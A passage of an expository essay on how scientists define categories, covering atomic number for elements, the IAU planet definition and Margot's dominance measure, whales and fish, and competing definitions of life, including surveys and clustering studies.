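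Meanwhile, the English physicist Henry Moseley had found a better criterion. In 1913 and 1914 he fired electrons at samples of the elements and measured the frequency of the X-rays they gave off. The square root of the frequency rose by nearly equal steps from one place in the periodic table to the next. For the main X-ray line, the frequency is close to ¾cR(Z − 1)², where c is the speed of light, R is a constant from the spectrum of hydrogen, and Z is the atomic number. Moseley took this whole number to be the positive charge of the nucleus, which physicists now explain by the number of protons. His measurements gave 27 for cobalt and 28 for nickel, although cobalt has the greater atomic weight.

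Even after these discoveries, chemists could have defined elements by something other than atomic number. Kasimir Fajans, who had worked out how radioactive decay moves atoms around the periodic table, wanted to count isotopes as different elements. On his definition there would now be more than 3,000 elements instead of 118. The Austrian chemist Fritz Paneth replied that chemists should ignore differences that don't affect chemistry. He and George de Hevesy had shown that one isotope can replace another in an electrochemical cell without changing the voltage. Paneth's side won, and by 1923 an international committee had adopted atomic number as the definition.

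### Why one number is enough

A neutral atom has as many electrons as protons, and the number of electrons determines how they arrange themselves around the nucleus. Atoms bond almost entirely through their outermost electrons. Sodium has eleven electrons, one of them alone in the outer shell and easily lost, so the metal reacts violently with water. Neon has ten, enough to fill its outer shell, and it reacts with almost nothing. A chemist who knows an element's atomic number can therefore predict most of its chemistry.

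Neutrons add mass, which affects chemistry much less than charge does. A bond between two atoms behaves roughly like a spring, and its rate of vibration is proportional to 1/√μ, where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the atoms. Replacing chlorine-35 with chlorine-37 in a bond with carbon slows the vibration by only 0.7%, but replacing ordinary hydrogen with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, slows it by 27%. Bonds to deuterium are therefore harder to break, and some reactions run about seven times more slowly.

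Hydrogen is therefore the awkward element for a definition based on atomic number. Chemists still use separate names and symbols for deuterium and for tritium, the isotope with two neutrons, which they do for no other element's isotopes. By contrast, zirconium and hafnium have different atomic numbers but behave so similarly that chemists didn't notice hafnium in zirconium ores until 1923. If chemists had classified elements strictly by chemical similarity, they would have drawn some boundaries differently. They accept a few such cases because the definition works well for the rest of the table.

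The atomic number is also less useful outside chemistry. Reactor engineers need to distinguish uranium-235 from uranium-238, which have the same atomic number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that classifying atoms by stability would cut across the periodic table, for instance by grouping tritium with carbon-14. The atomic number also needs a convention at the edge of the table, where nuclei fall apart almost at once. An official panel decided that a new element counts as discovered only if its nucleus lasts at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, roughly the time a nucleus needs to acquire electrons.

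### The vote on planets

Astronomers had no official definition of "planet" until 2006. The year before, a team led by the American astronomer Mike Brown had discovered Eris, a body beyond Neptune that is slightly smaller than Pluto but about a quarter more massive. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which approves names, had different procedures for planets and for small bodies, so its leaders thought they had to decide which Eris was before anyone could name it. IAU (2006) gives the definition that its members approved in Prague that August. A planet is a celestial body that meets three conditions:

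1. It orbits the Sun.
2. It has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape.
3. It has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two conditions, but it travels among thousands of other icy bodies in the Kuiper belt. The IAU put it in a new class, the dwarf planets, with Eris and the largest asteroid, Ceres. The majority was so large that nobody counted the votes. Members rejected another resolution that would have made dwarf planets a kind of planet.

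The definition is strict in form but inexact, because the IAU didn't say how round a body must be or how clear its orbit. Saturn's moon Mimas is round at 395 kilometres across, while the asteroid Vesta, at 538 kilometres, isn't. Thousands of asteroids share Jupiter's orbit, and National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) quotes the NASA scientist Ravi Kumar Kopparapu as saying that not even Earth or Jupiter has cleared its orbit. Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, answers that Jupiter's gravity keeps these asteroids in place. Clearing an orbit would then mean dominating it, which is sensible but isn't what the IAU wrote. Readers can still tell which bodies are planets because a footnote to the resolution lists all eight by name.

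The first condition also excludes planets of other stars, of which astronomers have found about 6,000. The IAU was defining planets in the Solar System only, and in 2018 one of its commissions produced a working definition for the others. These planets must have less than 13 times Jupiter's mass, above which a body can fuse deuterium, and less than about 1/25 of the mass of the object they orbit. But the commission took its lower limit from the 2006 definition, so that limit is just as vague.

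### Measuring dominance

The astronomer Jean-Luc Margot defended the IAU's decision but not its wording. In *What makes a planet?* (2006), he argued that astronomers can establish a new object's orbit long before they can see its shape. In 2024 he and two colleagues proposed a measurable version of the definition, after checking whether the known bodies fall into groups on their own.

They grouped the 35 most massive bodies in the Solar System other than the Sun using k-means clustering, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies as close as possible to the centre of its group. Sorted by orbit size, the bodies fell into two groups: moons and everything that orbits the Sun. Sorted by mass, the 18 that orbit the Sun split equally well in two ways: the eight planets and the rest, or the four giant planets, the four rocky planets and the rest.

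The sharpest division came from a measure of dominance. Margot had estimated the smallest mass a body needs to clear the zone around its orbit within ten billion years, roughly the lifetime of the Sun. For bodies that orbit the Sun, this minimum is 0.00124 × a^(9/8) Earth masses, where a is the average distance from the Sun in units of Earth's distance. Π is a body's actual mass divided by this minimum, so a body with Π above 1 can clear its zone.

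| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 318 | 5.2 | 40,000 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 810 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 0.39 | 130 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 1.5 | 54 |
| Ceres | 0.00016 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 39.5 | 0.03 |
| Eris | 0.0028 | 68 | 0.02 |

Mars has the lowest score of any planet in the Solar System, but its score is still more than a thousand times that of Ceres. Moving the threshold from 1 to 0.1 or 10 would therefore not reclassify anything. Margot and his colleagues also calculated scores for 5,443 planets outside the Solar System, and the lowest was about 85.

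They proposed that a planet must orbit a star, a brown dwarf (an object between a planet and a star in mass) or the remnant of a star. Its mass would have to exceed both the orbit-clearing mass and 10²¹ kilograms, the second limit being a substitute for roundness, and stay below the two upper limits of 2018. For those who found this too complicated, they offered a shorter version that keeps the condition about orbits and requires a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 Jupiter masses.

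The gap is real, but the clustering depends on the axes Margot and his colleagues chose. A geologist who plotted volcanic activity or internal layers might have found other groups. The split between moons and planets by size of orbit is also unsurprising, since moons have to stay close to their planets. Margot and his colleagues acknowledged that a scheme based on one planetary system might not suit others.

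Dominance also depends on location. By their formula, Pluto would score about 1.8 at Earth's distance from the Sun and count as a planet, while Mercury would score 0.7 at Pluto's distance and would not. The shorter version avoids this because Pluto's mass is only 1.3 × 10²² kilograms.

The IAU did not put the proposal to a vote at its 2024 assembly, and the next assembly is in 2027. Researchers have kept working on the criteria. Jagadeesh, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane*, used mass, radius and internal mass distribution, and found that Pluto falls outside the range of planets even without the orbit-clearing test. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) addresses how massive a body must be to become round.

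In July 2026 astronomers reported a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf, which orbits a star. They didn't know whether to call the object a moon or a planet. Under the shorter version of the definition, it would be a planet if its mass is less than 13 times Jupiter's.

### If Pluto, why not the Moon?

Many planetary scientists prefer to define planets by what they are like rather than where they orbit. In *Moons Are Planets*, Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021) argued that Galileo classed the Moon with Earth because both have complex geology, and that astronomers went on counting moons as planets until the 1920s. They found 149 examples since the 1960s of scientists calling large moons planets. They also noted that geologists speak of the "planetary" crust of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, which would make little sense if "planetary" excluded moons.

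This definition would add far more than Pluto. Brown (2026), in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet*, lists one asteroid, Earth's Moon, seventeen moons of other planets, and between 10 and 200 bodies in the Kuiper belt. He thinks anyone who denies that the Moon is a planet has already agreed that orbits matter. That is a good argument against people who want to restore only Pluto, such as NASA's administrator Jared Isaacman, who told a Senate committee in April 2026 that he was in the camp of "make Pluto a planet again". It doesn't work against Metzger, who accepts that the other bodies are planets too.

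The two sides also disagree about when and why astronomers stopped classing asteroids as planets. Margot compares Pluto to Ceres, which astronomers called a planet in the early nineteenth century and demoted, he says, after finding many similar bodies nearby. Metzger, Sykes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets*, found that astronomers didn't stop classing asteroids as planets until the 1950s, and that they did so because of how asteroids formed and what they were like, not because they share orbits.

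Metzger and his co-authors object to settling any classification by vote. Margot replies that experts vote on the fundamental constants, the geological time scale and the rules for naming animals. A vote can record an agreement among scientists, but it is a poor way to produce one. Chemists largely agreed by the time they adopted the atomic number through a committee, whereas the IAU's first working group on planets had failed to reach a consensus, and the committee that replaced it drafted its proposal in secret.

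### Carnap's four tests

The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague word by an exact one "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave four tests for the replacement:

1. Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old word, though it may differ considerably.
2. Exactness: explicit rules govern its use.
3. Fruitfulness: it allows scientists to state many general laws.
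4. Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three tests permit.

Carnap thought that a replacement for a concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false. The table applies his tests to elements and to three ways of defining planets.

| Test | Elements by atomic number | Planets by the 2006 vote | Planets by orbit-clearing mass | Planets as round bodies, moons included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
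| Similarity | Keeps nearly all the elements chemists already recognised | Loses Pluto | Loses Pluto | Adds the Moon and perhaps 100 or more others |
| Exactness | A whole number | "Cleared" and "nearly round" are vague | A formula | No clear line between round and not round |
| Fruitfulness | Explains most of chemistry | Tells how a body formed and what shares its orbit | The same, and for other stars | Groups bodies with similar geology |
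| Simplicity | One number | Three conditions | Five conditions, or three in the short version | One condition and an upper limit on mass |

The strict definition of an element passes every test. Moseley's atomic numbers were fruitful immediately, because they showed that three elements were missing between aluminium and gold, at 43, 61 and 75. Chemists and physicists had found all three by 1945.

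"Planet" is much less fruitful under any of its definitions. If a body has cleared its orbit, we know that it gathered or scattered most of the material near it, but not whether it has a solid surface. This definition groups Mercury with Jupiter, though Mercury is more like the Moon. A definition by roundness groups Mercury with the Moon, but also with Jupiter. No single property explains most of what astronomers want to know about planets, so they have to choose between a definition that suits the study of orbits and one that suits geology.

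Some astronomers prefer to do without an official definition. *Defining and cataloging exoplanets* (2011), which describes a widely used catalogue, calls one premature and probably too rigid for new discoveries, and notes that astronomers manage without one for quasars. Metzger and his co-authors cite a similar argument by Lisa Messeri, that the vagueness of the word "planet" had let different groups of scientists discuss their research without agreeing on a definition. However, Boyd's warning that a sharp line can damage a kind applies only weakly here, because the Solar System, at least, has no intermediate cases between Ceres and Mars for the line to misrepresent.

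### May we call a whale a fish?

Carnap's example of a fruitful replacement was the concept of fish. People once used the word for almost anything that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, roughly cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life. They did this because these animals have many more properties in common than water-dwellers in general, so the narrower concept supports a larger number of general statements.

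Both sides in the dispute over Pluto cite whales. Metzger and his co-authors use them to argue that scientists should correct popular classifications instead of adopting them, and they think the IAU adopted one when it defined planets. Wong uses them to argue that history matters more than appearance. Whales look like fish but descend from land mammals, and Pluto looks like a planet but is left over from a belt of material that Neptune's gravity kept from forming a planet.

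The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who defined specieslike clusters) used whales to argue that people are free to draw such boundaries as they like. In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), he imagines telling King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon could answer that his Hebrew word *dag* covers creatures that swim in the sea, which is what he needs to know when deciding whom to send after them. Solomon and a zoologist could agree on every fact about a whale's fins, hair and lungs. Alexander concluded that there is no further fact about whether it is a fish, and that sorting things differently is no more an error than drawing a national border differently. His main purpose was to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, partly because it spares them distress.

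Zack Davis, a programmer, replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), using dolphins as an example. He accepted that people's purposes determine which properties they pay attention to, but argued that once they have chosen the properties, the world determines which groupings predict them well. In his comparison, a political map can leave out mountains because its readers don't need them, but a map of mountains is worse if its maker leaves out Everest because their sister died there.

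Solomon's category passes Davis's test because water resists anything that moves through it, and fast swimmers of very different ancestry have therefore evolved streamlined bodies and fins. A person who learns that an animal is a *dag* can expect both. There are about 36,000 species of fish and fewer than 100 of whales and dolphins, so adding whales to the category barely changes what people can expect of a typical member. But a child who hears that a whale is a fish will wrongly expect it to have gills. A marine biologist who already knows about whales would lose nothing by calling them fish.

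The remaining dispute is whether benefits other than prediction, such as kindness or convenience, may also count in choosing a boundary. Alexander's case for counting them is strongest where everyone knows the relevant facts and the word mainly determines how people treat something. But scientists use words to pass on expectations to people who haven't examined the case, so within a science Davis seems right to count only prediction. On his view, a geologist can cite Pluto's glaciers as a reason to call it a planet, but having learned at school that there were nine planets doesn't count as one.

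Even zoologists' own rules don't settle whether whales are fish. Salmon are more closely related to whales than to sharks, because the ancestors of land animals branched off from the bony fish after the shark lineage had already separated. Most taxonomists now require a group to contain all the descendants of its common ancestor, so any group that includes both salmon and sharks must also include whales and humans. Taxonomists therefore don't treat fish as a proper group, though they still use the word.

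In 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil counted as fish oil. State law required inspectors to check fish oil before sale, and a merchant had refused to pay for the inspection of whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales aren't fish, but the jury decided against the merchant. The legislature soon changed the law to exclude whale oil. The law existed to protect buyers from bad oil, so legislators needed to know whether merchants were selling bad whale oil, and they couldn't learn that from the anatomy of whales.

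## Can "life" be defined by a cluster of properties?

Biologists have only one example of life to work from, because every known organism seems to descend from the same ancestor, whereas astronomers who argue about the definition of a planet can compare thousands of planets. Most biologists don't need a definition of life, since someone who studies oaks never has to ask whether an oak is alive. A definition matters more to researchers who look for life on other planets, build cells from chemicals or study how the first organisms arose, because they deal with things that have some properties of organisms and lack others. *What are definitions of life good for?* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2017) cites a catalogue that lists 40 definitions from 2002 alone.

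### Testing NASA's definition

A panel that NASA organised in 1992 produced the best-known definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Such a system can evolve only if its members reproduce and pass on their features with occasional changes, some of which affect how many offspring they leave.

Fire takes in fuel and oxygen, gives off carbon dioxide, grows, spreads, and keeps going while the matter in it is replaced. If metabolism were enough for life, fire would be hard to exclude. NASA's definition excludes it because flames don't inherit traits, so changes can't build up over generations. For example, a forest fire started with a candle burns like any other forest fire.

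Crystals are also highly ordered and can grow, and a broken piece can start a new crystal. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that clay crystals copy irregularities in their layers, and that the first things to evolve on Earth were made of clay. Nobody has shown that clay copies these irregularities well enough for natural selection to work on them, so on present evidence crystals fail NASA's test too.

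The definition does worse with mules, which are nearly always sterile because the 63 chromosomes they inherit from a horse (64) and a donkey (62) don't pair up properly. But a single rabbit can't evolve either, because only populations evolve. Abbott and Persson, in *The problem of defining life* (2026), point out that textbook lists mix evolution with properties of individuals, such as growth. As a result, neither an individual nor a population can meet every condition on such a list.

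A defender of NASA's definition can say that a mule is alive because evolving populations of horses and donkeys produced it. But those populations also produce hair and hooves, and a hoof isn't alive in the way a mule is. To distinguish the mule from the hoof, the defender needs another condition, such as metabolism, which NASA's wording covers only vaguely with "self-sustaining".

Whether viruses count as alive also depends on the word "self-sustaining". They evolve quickly, but they have no metabolism of their own and reproduce only inside cells. If "self-sustaining" means being able to live without other organisms, viruses don't qualify, but neither does *Rickettsia typhi*, a bacterium that causes typhus and lives only inside the cells of its hosts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* makes the same objection about parasites in general. Biologists disagree about whether viruses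 are alive. When Abbott informally asked 40 of them at Lund University in Sweden, they split almost exactly in half.

A definition that requires life to be chemical excludes software. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated world in which computer programs copied themselves with errors and competed for memory. Ray thought the programs were alive. Someone who disagrees can cite the definition, but without a reason why life has to be chemical, they are only stipulating that the programs are not alive.

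The definition requires only that a system be *capable* of Darwinian evolution, so Abbott and Persson are unfair to call it too narrow because an artificial cell is unlikely to have undergone such evolution. At least one artificial cell can evolve. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues made a bacterium with only 473 genes by stripping down the genome of a natural one. Other researchers later grew a nearly identical strain for 2,000 generations, and it adapted.

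Other conditions that biologists have proposed run into similar trouble when each has to distinguish life by itself.

| Condition | Non-living things that seem to meet it | Living things that seem to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in matter and energy | Fire | Dry seeds |
| Grows | Crystals | Adult insects |
| Reproduces | Prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold | Mules |
| Evolves by natural selection | The programs in Tierra | Any single organism |
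| Is made of cells | A wooden plank | None known |

Requiring all the conditions together removes most of the entries in the middle column, because fire has no cells and planks don't feed. But it adds entries to the right column, because an organism that fails any one condition then fails the whole definition.

One strict definition does fit the life we know. Carlos Mariscal and Ford Doolittle, a philosopher and a biologist, proposed treating "Life" as the name of a single group, the last common ancestor of all known organisms and its descendants, much as mammals are defined by descent. Mules therefore count as alive and fire doesn't, whatever properties they have. The status of viruses depends on their origins, and biologists have evidence that some arose from genes that escaped from cells and that others may be the remains of parasitic cells. But the definition is useless for NASA's search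 for life beyond Earth, because an organism on Mars with a separate origin could never count as alive, even if it ate, grew and reproduced.

### Cleland and Chyba: one example is too few

The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba argued in 2002 that searching for a definition of life was a mistake. In their view, a definition such as "a bachelor is an unmarried man" explains a word, and it needs no research because people decided what the word would mean. They held that "What is life?" is a question about nature, which nobody can answer by analysing a word.

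Cleland and Chyba compared defining life to defining water before chemists had a theory of molecules, when they could describe it only by properties such as being clear, wet and a good solvent. Alchemists called nitric acid "strong water". Studying the word "water" more carefully could not have shown that water is H2O and nitric acid is something else. Cleland and Chyba concluded that biologists need a theory of living systems first, and that arguing over definitions without one leads only to "interminable bickering".

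The comparison supports part of their conclusion. Biologists don't need a definition of life before they begin, just as chemists didn't need one of water. But Knuuttila and Loettgers point out that modern definitions of life, unlike early descriptions of water, rely on theories of evolution, heredity and thermodynamics instead of on appearance. For example, a definition that includes "capable of Darwinian evolution" already states part of a theory.

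Cleland also doubts that biologists could produce a good theory yet. All known life shares much of its chemistry, including DNA and the same twenty or so amino acids. With only this one example, biologists can't easily tell whether a shared feature is necessary for any life or an accident of descent from a particular ancestor. Cleland fears that a definition based on familiar life would make researchers overlook other kinds, so she recommends using tentative criteria and looking for anomalies, things that resemble familiar life in some ways and differ from it in others. She and Shelley Copley suggested in 2005 that microbes with a separate origin might live unnoticed on Earth.

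Looking for anomalies has its own risks. In 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported a bacterium from a Californian lake that seemed to use arsenic in its DNA in place of phosphorus. Two other groups found in 2012 that it still needed phosphorus and had ordinary DNA. *Science* retracted the original paper in 2025. The mistake came from impure samples, so no definition of life could have prevented it.

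Knuuttila and Loettgers describe the sceptics' combined advice as a double bind. Biologists are told to stop defining life and look for a theory, but also that they can't have a theory because they have only one example. Abbott and Persson add that researchers would need some idea of what life is to recognise a second example. That difficulty seems manageable, because someone looking for life on Mars can start by studying whatever roughly resembles organisms on Earth, then revise the list of relevant properties.

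The American philosopher Kelly Smith replied to the sceptics in 2016 that biologists today are less like alchemists than like planetary scientists before the discovery of planets around other stars, who had learned a lot from the one system they could study. Later discoveries support both sides. Gravity and the formation of planets from discs of gas and dust turned out to be general. But the first planet found around a Sun-like star, in 1995, was a giant that circled its star in about four days, while the giants in our own system all orbit far from the Sun. Theorists had mistaken an accident of one system for a rule, and Cleland expects biologists to make the same mistake.

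Smith also denied that a definition must give necessary and sufficient conditions that settle every case. He thought this ideal came from logic and the physical sciences and misrepresented biology.

### Machery: impossible or pointless

In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, Machery (2011) argued that defining life is either impossible, if researchers mean the everyday concept, or pointless, if they mean a scientific one.

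The argument about the everyday concept relies on the psychology of concepts. Philosophers have looked for definitions of ordinary words for more than two thousand years and have found very few. If the mind stored "murder" as "kill" plus further conditions, people ought to take longer to process "murder" than "kill", but Jerry Fodor and colleagues found no difference in 1980. People also sort typical members of a category faster than unusual ones, which a definition wouldn't explain, since a penguin meets the definition of a bird as fully as a robin does. Machery reviewed the main psychological theories of concepts, including prototype theories, and found that none of them includes necessary conditions for applying a word.

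This is good evidence that people don't have a hidden definition of life in their heads, but it is little help in deciding whether scientists should construct one. Zoologists, for example, constructed a definition of mammals although most people had never thought of one.

Machery's other argument is that several sciences study life, and he expected each to settle on a definition that suited its own work. People who study the origin of life want a permissive definition, because they work on things simpler than any modern cell. Researchers who claim to have created life in a computer ought to want a demanding one, because meeting a weak definition wouldn't be impressive. A definition based on evolution suits a chemist who can watch fast-copying molecules evolve in the laboratory, but not scientists using a probe on another planet, who can't wait thousands of years to watch something evolve.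 Machery asked which of these definitions would then tell us what life is.

He answered that none would. He considered the reply that life might be a natural kind, so every field would eventually reach the same definition, but objected that there is rarely only one way to sort things in nature.

He may well be right that the fields won't agree, but that makes their definitions pointless only if the sole aim was to find one that served everybody. Chemists and reactor engineers sort uranium atoms differently, and both ways of sorting are useful.

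### What scientists use definitions for

Leonardo Bich and Sara Green (2017) defended definitions of life by examining how researchers use them. They emphasized operational definitions, which connect the conditions for life to things researchers can build, measure or manipulate. A team that thinks life requires a membrane, a metabolism and a molecule that carries heredity knows which three things to combine in a test tube and can judge its progress. Another team might have a different list and do different experiments. Either definition can be useful without sorting every object into living and non-living.

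Knuuttila and Loettgers agree that the sceptics are wrong to treat definitions as devices for sorting, but they think operational definitions are only one type among several. Some definitions express a theory. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues, for example, define life in terms of organisms that maintain themselves, which excludes viruses. John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley define it in terms of lineages that collaborate in metabolism, which includes viruses because they take part in their hosts' metabolism. Each definition emphasizes something the other doesn't.

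Other definitions help people from different fields talk to each other. Knuuttila and Loettgers put NASA's definition in this group. A chemist may take "self-sustaining" to mean a set of reactions that keeps itself going, and a biologist may think of an animal feeding itself, but they can plan a project together without settling the difference. The definition's vagueness helps them do this, though it also makes the definition a poor way to decide whether viruses are alive.

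Researchers use another type of definition to decide what to look for. Astronomers can't visit planets around other stars, but when a planet passes in front of its star, some of the starlight shines through the planet's atmosphere, where gases absorb particular colours. An astronomer who assumes only that living things have a metabolism, and that metabolism releases gases, can search for oxygen or methane. But chemistry without life can produce the same gases. For example, sunlight can split water vapour, leaving oxygen behind when the hydrogen escapes into space. Astronomers therefore also need to know a good deal about lifeless planets.

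NASA had run into this problem on Mars in 1976 with its two Viking landers. In one experiment, a lander wetted the soil with nutrients containing radioactive carbon, and radioactive gas came off, as it would if microbes were digesting the nutrients. Another instrument found no convincing trace of organic molecules in the soil, and most scientists concluded that reactive chemicals had produced the gas. Cleland blames the trouble with the Viking experiments on a misguided definition of life. Knuuttila and Loettgers accept that this may be partly true but draw the broader lesson that researchers need to know as much as possible about the processes that occur on a planet without life.

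These replies show that a definition can be useful without being strict. They don't settle what "life" refers to, since a chemist could find NASA's wording helpful even if living things had nothing important in common.

### Life as a property cluster

The philosophers María Ferreira Ruiz and Jon Umerez proposed in 2018 that living things form a natural kind with blurred edges. They started from ten properties that textbooks commonly list, not all of which a living thing needs: cells, metabolism, a boundary, growth, reproduction, carbon chemistry, responses to the surroundings, self-maintenance, the ability to evolve, and staying far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which no energy is left to do anything.

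Antonio Diéguez had already argued that life is a homeostatic property cluster in Boyd's sense. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez thought that Boyd's conditions asked for too much here. Living things are so varied that a single set of mechanisms is unlikely to hold the cluster together in all of them, and some of their shared features may be accidents that later life could no longer change. They put three weaker conditions in place of Boyd's:

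1. A family of properties tends to occur together.
2. The combination is fairly stable in Slater's sense, so it would survive relevant changes in circumstances.
3. The category plays some role in scientific practice. It may support predictions, but it may also help researchers describe things, mark out a subject or decide what to look for.

On this account, viruses are expected borderline cases rather than counterexamples. A virus has heredity and evolves but lacks a metabolism, and there may be nothing more to find out about whether it is alive. A dry seed shows few of the ten properties until it gets water. The account also suits research on the origin of life. If chemical systems acquired the properties one after another, there need not have been a first living thing, just as there was no first member of a species that changed gradually.

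The philosopher Mark Bedau objects that explanations in terms of clusters don't say why these properties go together and others don't. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez reply that explaining why the properties go together is a job for biology, and that a theory of natural kinds only has to separate real kinds from arbitrary groups.

The reply is fair as a division of labour, but it drops the requirement that made Boyd's theory attractive, that a cause explain why the properties occur together. The gowns and lunches in ward 3 also occurred together, but their cause distinguished them from the rash. The cause matters even more for life, because two different causes could explain the cluster. Organisms might share their properties because they inherited them from one ancestor, as tigers share their stripes. Or the properties might depend on each other, so that they would occur together wherever life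 began.

Only the second possibility would justify using the cluster to search for life elsewhere, and there is some reason to believe it. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti designed a model of a minimal living system, the chemoton, with three linked parts: a cycle of reactions, a molecule that copies itself and a membrane. The cycle makes the raw materials for the other two, the membrane keeps the cycle's chemicals from drifting apart, and the copying molecule controls how fast the whole system grows and divides. This reasoning does not depend on DNA or on any particular ancestor. No similar argument shows that life must use the same amino acids as life on Earth.

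So Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez's second condition probably holds for part of their list and may fail for the rest. As long as biologists have only one example of life, they can test this only by building systems that aren't copied from existing cells. Their account allows for such tests, since researchers can add properties to the cluster or drop them and still be talking about life.

### The everyday concept

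Machery's claim about the everyday concept of life was based on studies of other words. In *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?* (2021), Beisbart and Reuter tested the concept itself in four online studies of English speakers.

In the first, 102 people named up to three features that characterise living things or distinguish them from non-living things. The most common answers were growth, breathing, reproduction and nutrition. About 47% named growth, but only about one in ten mentioned cells or what living things are made of.

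In the second study, people estimated what percentage of living species have each of ten features. About two-thirds said that every species is made of organic matter, and about as many said that every species has cells. Only around half said that every species reproduces, and the figures for growth and nutrition were similar. In the third study, people said how surprised they would be to hear of a living species without a given feature, which psychologists use as a measure of how much else seems to depend on that feature. A species without cells would surprise them most.

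The fourth study came closest to testing for a strict definition. Each of 264 people read about a newly found or newly produced entity that had two of three features (cells, nutrition and reproduction) but lacked the third. They then rated on a seven-point scale whether it was a living being. On average, people agreed that things without nutrition or without reproduction could be alive. When the entity wasn't made of cells, 52% accepted that it was a living being, 36% denied it, and 12% chose the midpoint.

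So most participants did not accept even the strongest candidate for a necessary condition, which fits Machery's prediction. Beisbart and Reuter nevertheless conclude that people think of life as a natural kind with an essence. On their reading, people identify living things by what they visibly do, believe that something deeper makes them alive, and leave scientists to discover what that is. People rate cells as universal because cells are the best current guess, but they remain willing to be corrected. This would make "life" similar to "water" on Putnam's account, though experiments on "water" have also given that account mixed support.

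Beisbart and Reuter admit that their data are also compatible with family resemblance and with property clusters. They prefer their own reading because, they argue, a cluster wouldn't explain why one or two features seem nearly universal while others don't. This objection is weak because a cluster can include features that all its members have. In Bailey's terms, such a class is polythetic without being fully polythetic. The survey answers may also reflect schooling. Pupils learn that all organisms consist of cells, and someone who repeats this might be remembering a biology lesson rather than expressing a belief about essences.

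In the last three studies, Beisbart and Reuter excluded about half of those they recruited, mostly for answers that conflicted with science, such as denying that nearly all living species are made of atoms. In the second study, this reduced the share of Christians from 38% to 27%. Without the exclusions, only about half of the participants said that all living species have cells. The studies therefore describe how people with a roughly scientific outlook use the word "life", rather than people in general. Even a perfect survey couldn't show whether life has an essence, just as asking goldsmiths about gold in 1700 wouldn't have revealed how many protons a gold atom has.

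### Sixty-eight experts

In *What Lives?* (2025 preprint, published in a journal in 2026), Bender, Kofman and colleagues asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life in about three sentences. They used 68 definitions, including two of their own.

The answers varied widely. The physicist Chris Adami wrote that life is "information that can replicate itself", and the cell biologist František Baluška offered "Living Cells and All Their Constructs". Chris Fields wrote that to be alive is "to be considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive". A few declined to give a definition. Bender and colleagues sorted the answers by hand and found that 54% treated life as a matter of degree.

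They then had three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, score the agreement between every pair of definitions from −1 (opposed) to 1 (aligned). Each model scored each pair six times, and the final score was the average of all eighteen. A clustering program grouped definitions with similar scores, and another program drew the definitions as points on a flat map.

The averaged scores gave eight groups. Two of them, one about self-maintaining systems with goals and the other about systems that use energy to organise themselves, together contained 45 of the 68 definitions and overlapped on the map. Bender and colleagues concluded that definitions of life form a continuous landscape rather than separate camps.

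The models' scores broadly agreed, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.81. The groupings varied more. The program found between seven and eleven groups depending on the model, and only 53.7% of the pairs of definitions were either together under all three models or apart under all three. Some of the continuity also comes from the method. A scale with many intermediate values tends to produce intermediate scores, and the program that drew the map was chosen for keeping close neighbours together, so the distances between far-off points mean little. The experts were hand-picked, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge, so the size of a group doesn't show how many scientists share its view.

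Even if the continuum is real, it is a continuum of opinions. If 68 people in 1600 had explained what makes gold gold, some would have mentioned its colour, others its weight, others the influence of the Sun, and many a mixture of these. Their answers might have formed a continuum, although there are no intermediate cases between gold and platinum. A sharp division among experts wouldn't show a sharp division in nature either. The study is more useful as a guide to where experts disagree, for instance over whether being alive depends partly on an observer, an idea found in 43% of the definitions.

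### Scoring snowflakes and sperm

Abbott and Persson studied particular entities rather than opinions about life. They collected 33 criteria from textbooks and articles and chose 32 entities that they expected to cause difficulties. Seventeen were clearly living, including humans, brewer's yeast, *Wolbachia* (a bacterium that lives inside insect cells) and the Amazon molly (an all-female fish that produces clones of itself). Eight were non-living, including snowflakes, clay crystals, prions and memes (ideas that spread by imitation). The other seven were doubtful: two viruses, a virus that infects other viruses, a viroid (a bare loop of infectious RNA), sperm, red blood cells and plastids (the parts of plant cells that include chloroplasts).

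They scored each entity 1 or 0 on each criterion and used a clustering program to group entities with similar scores. The program separated all seventeen organisms from all eight non-living things. It grouped red blood cells, sperm and plastids with the organisms, close to the parasitic bacteria, and the viruses and the viroid with the non-living things. The margin was small, since red blood cells and sperm met 14 or 15 criteria and the viruses 12 or 13.

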